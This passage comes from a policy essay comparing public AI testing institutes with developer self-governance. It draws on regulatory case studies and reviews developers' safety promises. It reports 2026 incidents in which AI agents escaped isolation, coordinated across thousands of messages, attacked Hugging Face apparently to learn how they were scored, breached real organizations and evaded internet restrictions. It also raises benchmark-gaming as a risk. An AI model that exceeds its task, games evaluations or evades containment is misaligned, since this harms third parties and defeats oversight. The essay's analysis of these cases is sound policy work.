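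Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled began to move uncontrollably. NASA researchers had already found that airline pilots took much longer to react to abnormal events than official guidance allowed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

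The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of the company's aircraft programmes. Some of them were new to the work. They had to check whatever the FAA had not delegated and audit the Boeing unit that handled the delegated work. The FAA initially let Boeing approve about 40 per cent of the certification plans and later handed over more, along with safety documents on MCAS.

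Comparing 45 auditors with the 1,500 people they audited proves little by itself, since auditors are nearly always outnumbered. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify MCAS. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the government. An employee with a doubt had to try to resolve it inside the company before taking it to the FAA's engineers.

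A committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable to delegation. According to the Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the FAA at first kept control of 58 of the 93 certification plans, and it delegated the flight-control system only after several years. The committee called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned against dismantling it. KCUR, a public radio station, reports that the committee found no evidence that certification would have turned out differently without delegation. The international reviewers, by contrast, believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

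These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. An FAA engineer who had only the scattered documents might well have approved MCAS too. The international reviewers accepted that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The secretary's committee described its approach as collaborative, "not investigatory", so its failure to find evidence carries less weight than if it had looked for some.

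In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. Critics of government AI testing can cite this finding because the FAA certified the 737 MAX despite having decades of experience and legal power over every American airliner.

But the case counts at least as strongly against relying on a manufacturer's own tests. Few companies have had better commercial reasons to avoid an accident than Boeing. American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months, and the grounding cost the company around 20 billion dollars. It had the expertise to find the fault, and one of its pilots more or less found it. But nobody outside the company knew enough to ask about that simulator session. This is a clear example of information capture, and an agency with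 fewer engineers would have been more exposed to it.

The FAA has since tried a simple way of checking its delegates, which is withdrawing some of their authority. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the last approval a newly built aircraft needs, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After a door-sized panel blew out of a Boeing jet in midair in 2024, the FAA capped production of the MAX, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026).

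From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued some of the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that over eight months the quality findings were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, so in July it gave the job back to Boeing. The arrangement resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It would not have caught the MCAS fault, which was in the design rather than the manufacture. But it gave the FAA evidence about its delegate, which the FAA could collect only because it still had inspectors who could do the work themselves.

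### Volkswagen's emissions tests

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the notice of violation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015.

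The software had no aims of its own and did what its makers intended. So even if alignment is easy, a model may behave differently after a trial than it did during one. A dishonest developer could train a model to refuse dangerous requests only when they resemble a well-known benchmark.

The first evidence came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. The engineers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times. Both cars had passed the standard test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality agency.

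Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. In December 2014 it announced a recall of almost 500,000 cars for a software update, and the board's laboratory then tested repaired cars. When emissions remained high, the board's engineers devised new tests to find out why. The board and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The scandal has cost it more than 30 billion euros.

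Critics of public testing can fairly point out that the EPA had certified these cars for six years using a test that any manufacturer could anticipate, and that a few academics exposed the problem for less than $100,000. But the academics did not know why their readings were so high and could not make Volkswagen explain them. California had a laboratory that could check each excuse, and Volkswagen needed the state's approval to sell new models there.

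In Europe a public laboratory achieved much less. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, two to four times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, but it had no power over manufacturers. The national authorities with that power failed to look for cheating software before the American disclosure. A European Parliament inquiry in 2017 called this failure maladministration.

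Britain's AISI and the American CAISI have no power over developers, so they are closer to the Joint Research Centre than to the California Air Resources Board. Independent academics are also in a weaker position with AI than they were with diesel cars, because anyone can borrow a car to test but only the developer can provide a model before release.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

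The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a widely admired example of industry self-governance. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Power companies founded INPO by the end of that year, and every American operator of a nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other companies inspects and grades each plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare.

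Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. Federal regulation also became stricter after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much of this INPO achieved. But its members do not seem to have relied on each other's efforts as the early members of Responsible Care did. As Rees's title suggests, this may be because each company believed that another serious accident anywhere might close the whole industry. Most of them also had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching each other their methods.

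The companies also had financial reasons to care about the grades. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all operators to contribute if an accident at one plant does more damage than its owner's insurance covers. Each can owe more than $150 million per reactor.

INPO also had a public regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close. During the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The closure made the owner act on INPO's criticism. When INPO told it that its recovery plans were inadequate, the top executives left.

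The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't deserve all the credit for making nuclear plants safer, since it had already existed for four years when Three Mile Island melted down. Reviewers from the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew from the inside how a well-run plant worked, which few government inspectors did at the time. But both bodies missed the danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant's owner postpone a safety inspection largely to spare the company the expense.

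INPO's secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about plant safety. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group because the industry had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Operators may well be more candid when their admissions stay private, but this secrecy keeps the reports from nearby towns and from courts that have to decide what reasonable care would have been.

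INPO therefore depended heavily on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one company's accident might bring another more business. They have no mutual insurer and no equivalent of the NRC. They may still fear that one company's disaster would bring strict laws for all of them, which could lead them to watch each other.

The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar problem, because oil companies also compete with each other. In 2011 it recommended that the industry set up a safety institute modelled on INPO, but only as a supplement to stronger public regulation. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, also works under a federal agency.

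### The FDA and laboratory-developed tests

Hospitals and specialist laboratories often design their own medical tests, such as those for rare genetic diseases, and run them in-house without selling them as kits. The FDA's long attempt to regulate these laboratory-developed tests is a clearer case of mission creep than anything AI institutes have done yet.

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976. In 1992 the agency asserted that laboratory-developed tests were devices too, though it generally chose not to enforce the rules against them. In 2014 it proposed to start enforcing them, then dropped the plan. Congress later considered a bill that would have settled the question but did not pass it. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have applied the device requirements to these tests in stages over four years. The agency estimated that 1,200 laboratories offered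 about 80,000 such tests, and that the rule would cost more than a billion dollars a year.

Two laboratory associations challenged the rule, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Judge Sean Jordan held that the law on devices covers physical products, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service. He added that Congress had dealt with laboratories separately in a 1988 law, which a different agency administers. The Supreme Court had ruled the year before that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which made the FDA's position harder to defend. The agency did not appeal and formally withdrew the rule that September. The first requirements would have applied five weeks after the judgment, so no laboratory had to meet them.

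The FDA had respectable reasons for wanting this power. Theranos, a start-up that became notorious for unreliable blood tests, had taken advantage of the gap in enforcement. When laboratories applied for emergency approval of their Covid-19 tests in 2020, FDA officials found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 applications.

But the pandemic also provided the best argument against the rule. In February 2020, laboratories that had working tests could not use them without emergency authorization from the FDA, while the government's own test was faulty. The FDA relaxed the requirement at the end of the month, after the virus had begun to spread.

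Neither side can cite this case without qualification. It confirms that an agency may try to expand its jurisdiction even when Congress has declined to do so. But the FDA could already keep devices off the market and stretched the definition of a device, rather than starting as an adviser and gradually acquiring power. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power.

The restraint worked, but the FDA's claim stood for 33 years before this ruling, and laboratories had to plan around the possibility that the agency would enforce it. A law stating what an AI institute may not do would let a court intervene much sooner.

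### A random-number standard and the NSA

Pressure on a technical body can also come from inside the government. Encryption needs numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that now houses CAISI, recommended four methods of generating them. The NSA had promoted one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG. Private companies do not have to follow NIST's recommendations, but federal agencies generally have to buy encryption products that follow them, so the recommendations influence much of the market.

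The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator uses a secret number *s* to compute the point *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then computes *sP*, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

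NIST's document gave the values of *P* and *Q* without explaining where they came from. Suppose that whoever chose them knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. From one output, this person can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits and so recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *e* gives

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

which reveals the next secret number and, from it, every later output. The person can then read messages whose encryption depends on those outputs.

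Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *e*, and nobody has publicly proved that it does. NIST kept the method in its recommendations for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG within days, and dropped it from its draft revision the following April.

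Some companies had already built the method into their products. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had secretly altered its firewall software. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's value of *Q* with another, presumably one whose *e* they knew. Someone else had therefore used a design that the NSA may have wanted as its own secret way in.

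This case weakens the argument that a body without legal powers is hardly worth capturing. Stigler's four favours are things that an industry wants, and they do not include the ability to read other people's messages. NIST had no power over any company, but its reputation led people to install what it recommended. An AI institute's tests could attract similar interest. For instance, a security agency might prefer that a public benchmark leave out a hacking skill that the agency itself uses.

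NIST's weakness was that it deferred to people who knew more. According to its records, one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where *Q* had come from and learned that the NSA did not want the matter discussed publicly. After the leak, NIST's advisory committee asked outside experts to investigate. The experts recommended in 2014 that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could evaluate the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Their remedy for this kind of capture was more expertise in the civilian agency, along with a more open process for developing standards.

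### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the country's main figures on jobs and prices. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The bureau revises its estimates every month because many employers answer its survey late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, said that a commissioner has no opportunity to change the numbers.

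Trump nominated E. J. Antoni to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Economists from both parties objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

Meanwhile the bureau kept publishing bad news under its deputy commissioner, with no sign that it was trying to please the president. In September it announced that it had probably overestimated the number of jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. The following February it cut its estimate of job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

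Critics are right that the director of an AI institute could be dismissed in the same way. The law gives the commissioner a four-year term but does not prevent a president from ending it early. A director who reported serious faults in a model that the government wanted to promote might lose the job.

The case gives less support to the fear that the findings themselves will change. The bureau follows published methods and a fixed timetable. Its staff check their early estimates against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all employers, and private companies publish their own employment estimates. Anyone who tampered with the monthly figure would have had to explain the discrepancy later.

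An AI institute has few of these protections. It decides which models to test and whether to publish, so a nervous director could skip an awkward test. A fixed list of tests and a duty to publish would make that harder.

A lack of resources did more visible harm to the statistics than the dismissal did. Earlier in 2025, the bureau had stopped collecting prices in three cities to save money and staff time. A government shutdown that autumn left the country without an official inflation figure for October.

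### What restrained each abuse

| Case | Claim it tests | Outcome | What restrained the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Manufacturers can test themselves | The FAA certified a system it did not understand | The FAA's grounding order, after 346 deaths |
| Volkswagen | Outside researchers can replace state testers | Academics found the excess pollution and public agencies forced an admission | California's laboratory and the power to withhold approval |
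| INPO | An industry can police itself | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns | Peer pressure, shared insurance and the NRC |
| Laboratory-developed tests | Agencies outgrow their task | The FDA claimed 80,000 tests and lost | A federal court |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A body without powers is not worth capturing | NIST recommended a suspect method for seven years | Outside cryptographers and a leak |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Politicians punish unwelcome results | The commissioner lost her job, but the bad news continued | Published methods and independent records |

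Companies changed course mainly when a public body could stop them from selling or operating something. Government agencies changed course when a court overruled them or when outsiders could check their work. The power to block products was useful against Volkswagen, but the FDA also tried to extend it to 80,000 laboratory tests. A government that gives an AI institute this power therefore needs courts that can limit its use.

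An institute that only tests needs outsiders who can repeat its tests. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the algorithm in full. They could not have found a similar weakness in the classified cyber benchmarks that the NSA is now helping to write.

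## How developers' own testing and promises have held up

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Leading developers also publish system cards, which report the results of their tests on new models. The Seoul promises were voluntary, as were the eight commitments sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Critics of AI institutes can reasonably ask what a public tester would add.

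Developers also let in outside evaluators, who sometimes report awkward findings. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to review its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is severely critical of the industry, still credits OpenAI with strong external testing in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

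Competition for staff may push companies in the same direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

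### Costly restraint

Decisions that cost a company revenue are better evidence of its commitment to safety than a published framework, which costs little to produce. OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks that summer. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause in the training and use of its most capable models with outside tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

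Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, from February to June. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that it also postponed some product launches. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is using the time to move more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and to run its most sensitive models on restricted computers that are harder to steal from. Its staff have also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

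No law required any of this, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the November delay. He called six weeks, which would be half of a three-month lead, substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is also smaller than it sounds, because small-scale research continues inside the company, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Even if all work stopped for six weeks, a company moving at twice last year's pace would achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what would have taken 92 weeks at last year's pace.

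*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. It adds that the company released new models in September and again on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Anthropic announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors did not think the delay costly, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, which obliged some funds to buy.

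Even so, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move the date. The best public evidence for this voluntary restraint is the prospectus the company filed in October, which mentioned a delay of more than a month. The law requires a prospectus to be true, and a false statement in it could bring penalties.

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more systematically whether companies keep their word. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

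The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average score was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most 66.7 per cent would average less than that.) The theory of externalities predicts some neglect of this protection.

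But a company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Only one commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did, and a sensible company keeps some of its security measures secret. Other scores were too generous, as many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures because they had no models that made any.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Ball praises, averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. This gives some support to self-governance. The Forum may have helped its members, or the largest and most careful developers may have been the ones that joined. Wang and colleagues also found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had kept the promise to share information with government, both by signing agreements that gave the US institute access to their models. They could not have kept the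 promise this way without a public body to test the models.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. They accept that low scores may be natural in so young an industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could do much better without developing new practices.

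The frameworks were weakest on the details an outsider would need to tell whether a company had broken its commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how severity would be measured. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", without making clear who would decide.

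California now fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. The fines make developers' promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because a statement that a company "may consider" pausing is almost impossible to violate, unlike a commitment to pause at a measurable threshold.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Fortune (2025) reported that the lowest-graded of the eight companies in the previous edition of the index received a D or D-.

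Axios cautions in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Mistral complained that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves.

Leaving out existential safety, one of the six categories, doesn't change the grades much. That category deals mainly with losing control of AI, so a reader who thinks alignment is easy might discount it, and all nine companies did worst or equal worst there. A simple average of the published letter grades in the other five categories gives Anthropic about a B-, and the three failing companies still fail.

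All these scorecards rely mostly on what companies chose to disclose. The researchers could not distinguish a company that protects its weights well but says nothing from one that neglects them, though someone with access to the company could.

### Promises with a way out

In the version of its framework that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its explicit promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

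The companies' reasoning has some merit, because a careful developer that stops while others carry on loses its customers and may not make the world any safer. This is the free riding that Olson described, and it explains why voluntary promises are least reliable when competition is closest. Amodei himself warned in his September essay that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Brookings had used the same phrase two years earlier when it argued for enforceable safety standards that apply to everyone.

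Later pledges had similar conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Neither said what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether it could end.

Anthropic's November delay had no such condition. The company had withdrawn its promise in February but held back anyway, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do. Its restraint is to its credit, but customers, insurers and courts have little to rely on. Anthropic could do more than it promised one year and only the minimum the next, particularly now that it has shareholders to answer to.

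Anthropic is also trying out a new rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model to research how to make the next one more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The pause gives human researchers time to study the model, but Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work.

Developers control their evaluators' access, as the Associated Press reported, and sometimes have a good reason to restrict it. In August 2026 Anthropic suspended outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities for several weeks while it improved its security, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The evaluators had to wait whether or not the suspension was justified.

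Amodei has since proposed evaluators who work inside a company with nearly as much access as an employee, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept them. These evaluators could provide much of the information the scorecards lacked. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks how the evaluators would be selected. If the developer chooses them, they will see a great deal but will have the same reason to please it that Gujarat's auditors had to please the factories that chose them.

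### What the developers missed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 test developers' checks more directly than any scorecard. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

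METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

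Developers could also be slow to tell the people affected. In one case, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed without authorization in June. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government in September. Until then, the government could not check what had happened to its system.

Internal checks sometimes worked. On 20 September an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped the run. The company's own tests also caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use the model.

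Some of these failures depend on AI systems having unwanted aims, and others would happen with perfectly obedient ones.

| Failure | Example | If alignment were easy |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured tests | Anthropic's models reached real organizations | Would remain |
| Weak containment | OpenAI's agents were not isolated as intended | Would remain, though the agents themselves would not exploit it |
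| Slow detection | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended | Would remain |
| Late disclosure | Australia waited until September to hear about Medicare | Would remain |
| Agents exceeding their task | The attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-6.1 Astra in testing | Would disappear |

Misconfigured tests are the clearest case of a failure that better alignment would not prevent. If testers tell an obedient model to break into a practice network but connect it to a real one by mistake, it will break into the real one because it is doing what they asked.

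Agents fully aligned with OpenAI's goals would have stayed inside their containment, so the Hugging Face attack would not have happened in that form. But the containment would still have been weak, and a criminal who gained control of the agents could have exploited it. A developer that learns about an attack from its victim would also be slow to notice a theft.

A company that has caused harm has reason to establish the facts before disclosing it, and some reason to hope that nobody will ask. Both reasons apply equally to a data leak caused by ordinary software, so late disclosure has nothing to do with a model's aims.

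Assuming that alignment is easy also weakens some of the evidence in the developers' favour. OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were largely responses to agents that went beyond their instructions. Neither would have been necessary if alignment were easy, and they are weak evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would give up to prevent criminals from misusing an obedient model. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months and the work on protecting its weights are more relevant, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands whatever its own aims are.

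The incidents also bear on the separate question of whether the condition holds today. Nobody at OpenAI intended hundreds of agents to attack another company to learn how a test worked. Engineers may soon solve such problems, but it is hard to argue that systems in the summer of 2026 reliably pursued what their developers intended.

None of this shows that a government would have done better. The Associated Press reports that the American institute kept a low profile on safety testing during the year of these attacks, and that in August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. Public testers have found faults that developers missed, but spotting the July attack as it happened would have required standing access to OpenAI's training systems, which no institute had.

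### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026), each company agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

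He said he would name somebody to oversee it, and a few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press notes, however, that the administration has not said how it will monitor what the companies do. The 2023 White House commitments had the same gap, which Wang and colleagues considered the commitments' main design flaw.

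The accord goes one step further than those commitments by bringing in an auditor. The value of the audit depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If so, a company could comply fully by hiring a friendly firm to examine something harmless. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Wheeler is concerned with how to ensure that the companies' decisions serve the public interest. An accurate audit of a company's own policy would not ensure that by itself.

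In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, recalls that the social media company Meta set up its own forms of oversight from about 2018, and that jury trials nearly a decade later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children. She agrees with the free-market critics that existing laws on negligence and defective products cover AI companies, but she wants officials to enforce those laws vigorously and Congress to consider compulsory testing as well. Her example supports the critics' faith in courts more than in self-governance, although the courts took a long time.

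Defenders of self-governance can make a good case that the companies corrected themselves faster than any agency could have. OpenAI moved to contain its agents on the day it identified them, and within two months it had paused training twice and was about to shelve a finished model. An agency would have had to learn that the training run existed, and would then have needed legal authority to stop it and quite possibly a lawyer to defend the decision. City Journal argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures on AI.

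History supports the objection that government acts slowly. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), which favours regulation, concedes that it almost always arrives well after the damage. Doctors identified black lung, the miners' disease, in the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969. The column is more critical of the delay that AI companies consider acceptable. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting a lighter touch because the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Some of those harms would be externalities, which fall on people who neither make nor buy the technology.

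The argument from speed is a strong objection to a regulator that would have to approve each correction, but a much weaker one to a public tester, who would leave OpenAI just as free to stop a training run. The argument also applies only once a company knows that something is wrong. In July, OpenAI took a long time to notice the problem, though it acted quickly once it did. With the Medicare portal, it was slow to tell the government even after it knew.

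Companies may also correct themselves quickly because they fear government intervention. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to the nuclear operators' institute credits peer review with making reactors safer and warns that review by people who do not know what they are looking for can be worse than nothing. But he thinks industries police themselves partly because the state might otherwise impose something more onerous, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to make that threat credible in AI. To make the threat credible again, officials would need to be able to judge whether a company had really fixed a fault. After the Hugging Face attack, the detailed public accounts came from OpenAI and private researchers.

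## How the US and UK institutes have behaved

By the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the American institute had stopped publishing its test reports, apparently because White House officials had told it to. Critics had predicted political trouble for years, but most expected a testing office to gather power and use it against companies, rather than lose the ability to publish its own work.

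### Who changed the institutes' tasks

Paul Winfree, a former budget official in the Trump administration, called the American institute unlawful when it was less than a year old. He argued in the National Review article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that Congress had neither created the institute nor given it money. He complained that it had taken $10 million from a fund for modernizing government technology and seemed to benefit from another $337 million meant for rural broadband. Large technology companies had just asked Congress to write the institute into law, which Winfree considered a classic case of regulatory capture.

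He was right that no statute established the institute, and Congress was still debating one two years later. His complaint about money is weaker now, because Congress gives CAISI a regular allocation. The $337 million is more than thirty times that allocation, and published accounts of CAISI's budget show nothing of that size. The institute also did not become a regulator.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more concerned about NIST, the institute's parent agency. CNAS's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (2024) argued that NIST had succeeded by keeping politics out of measurement. It warned that asking NIST to evaluate AI systems itself, and giving it an increasingly politicized institute, would put that neutrality at risk. NIST had already damaged its reputation once, when it deferred to the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG.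 CNAS was right to expect political interference, but in 2026 it came from the White House rather than the testers.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, has made a narrower complaint, about tests for existential risk. His complaint is strongest if alignment is easy, because a test of whether a model might escape human control would then measure a danger that hardly exists. It does not apply to tests of whether a model helps people hack or build weapons. Kratsios also wants CAISI to have more resources.

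Both governments have since narrowed their institutes' tasks in roughly this direction. When Britain renamed AISI in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. When Lutnick renamed the American institute four months later, he gave it a similar list of dangers. He also added new work, including assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that he thought would burden American companies.

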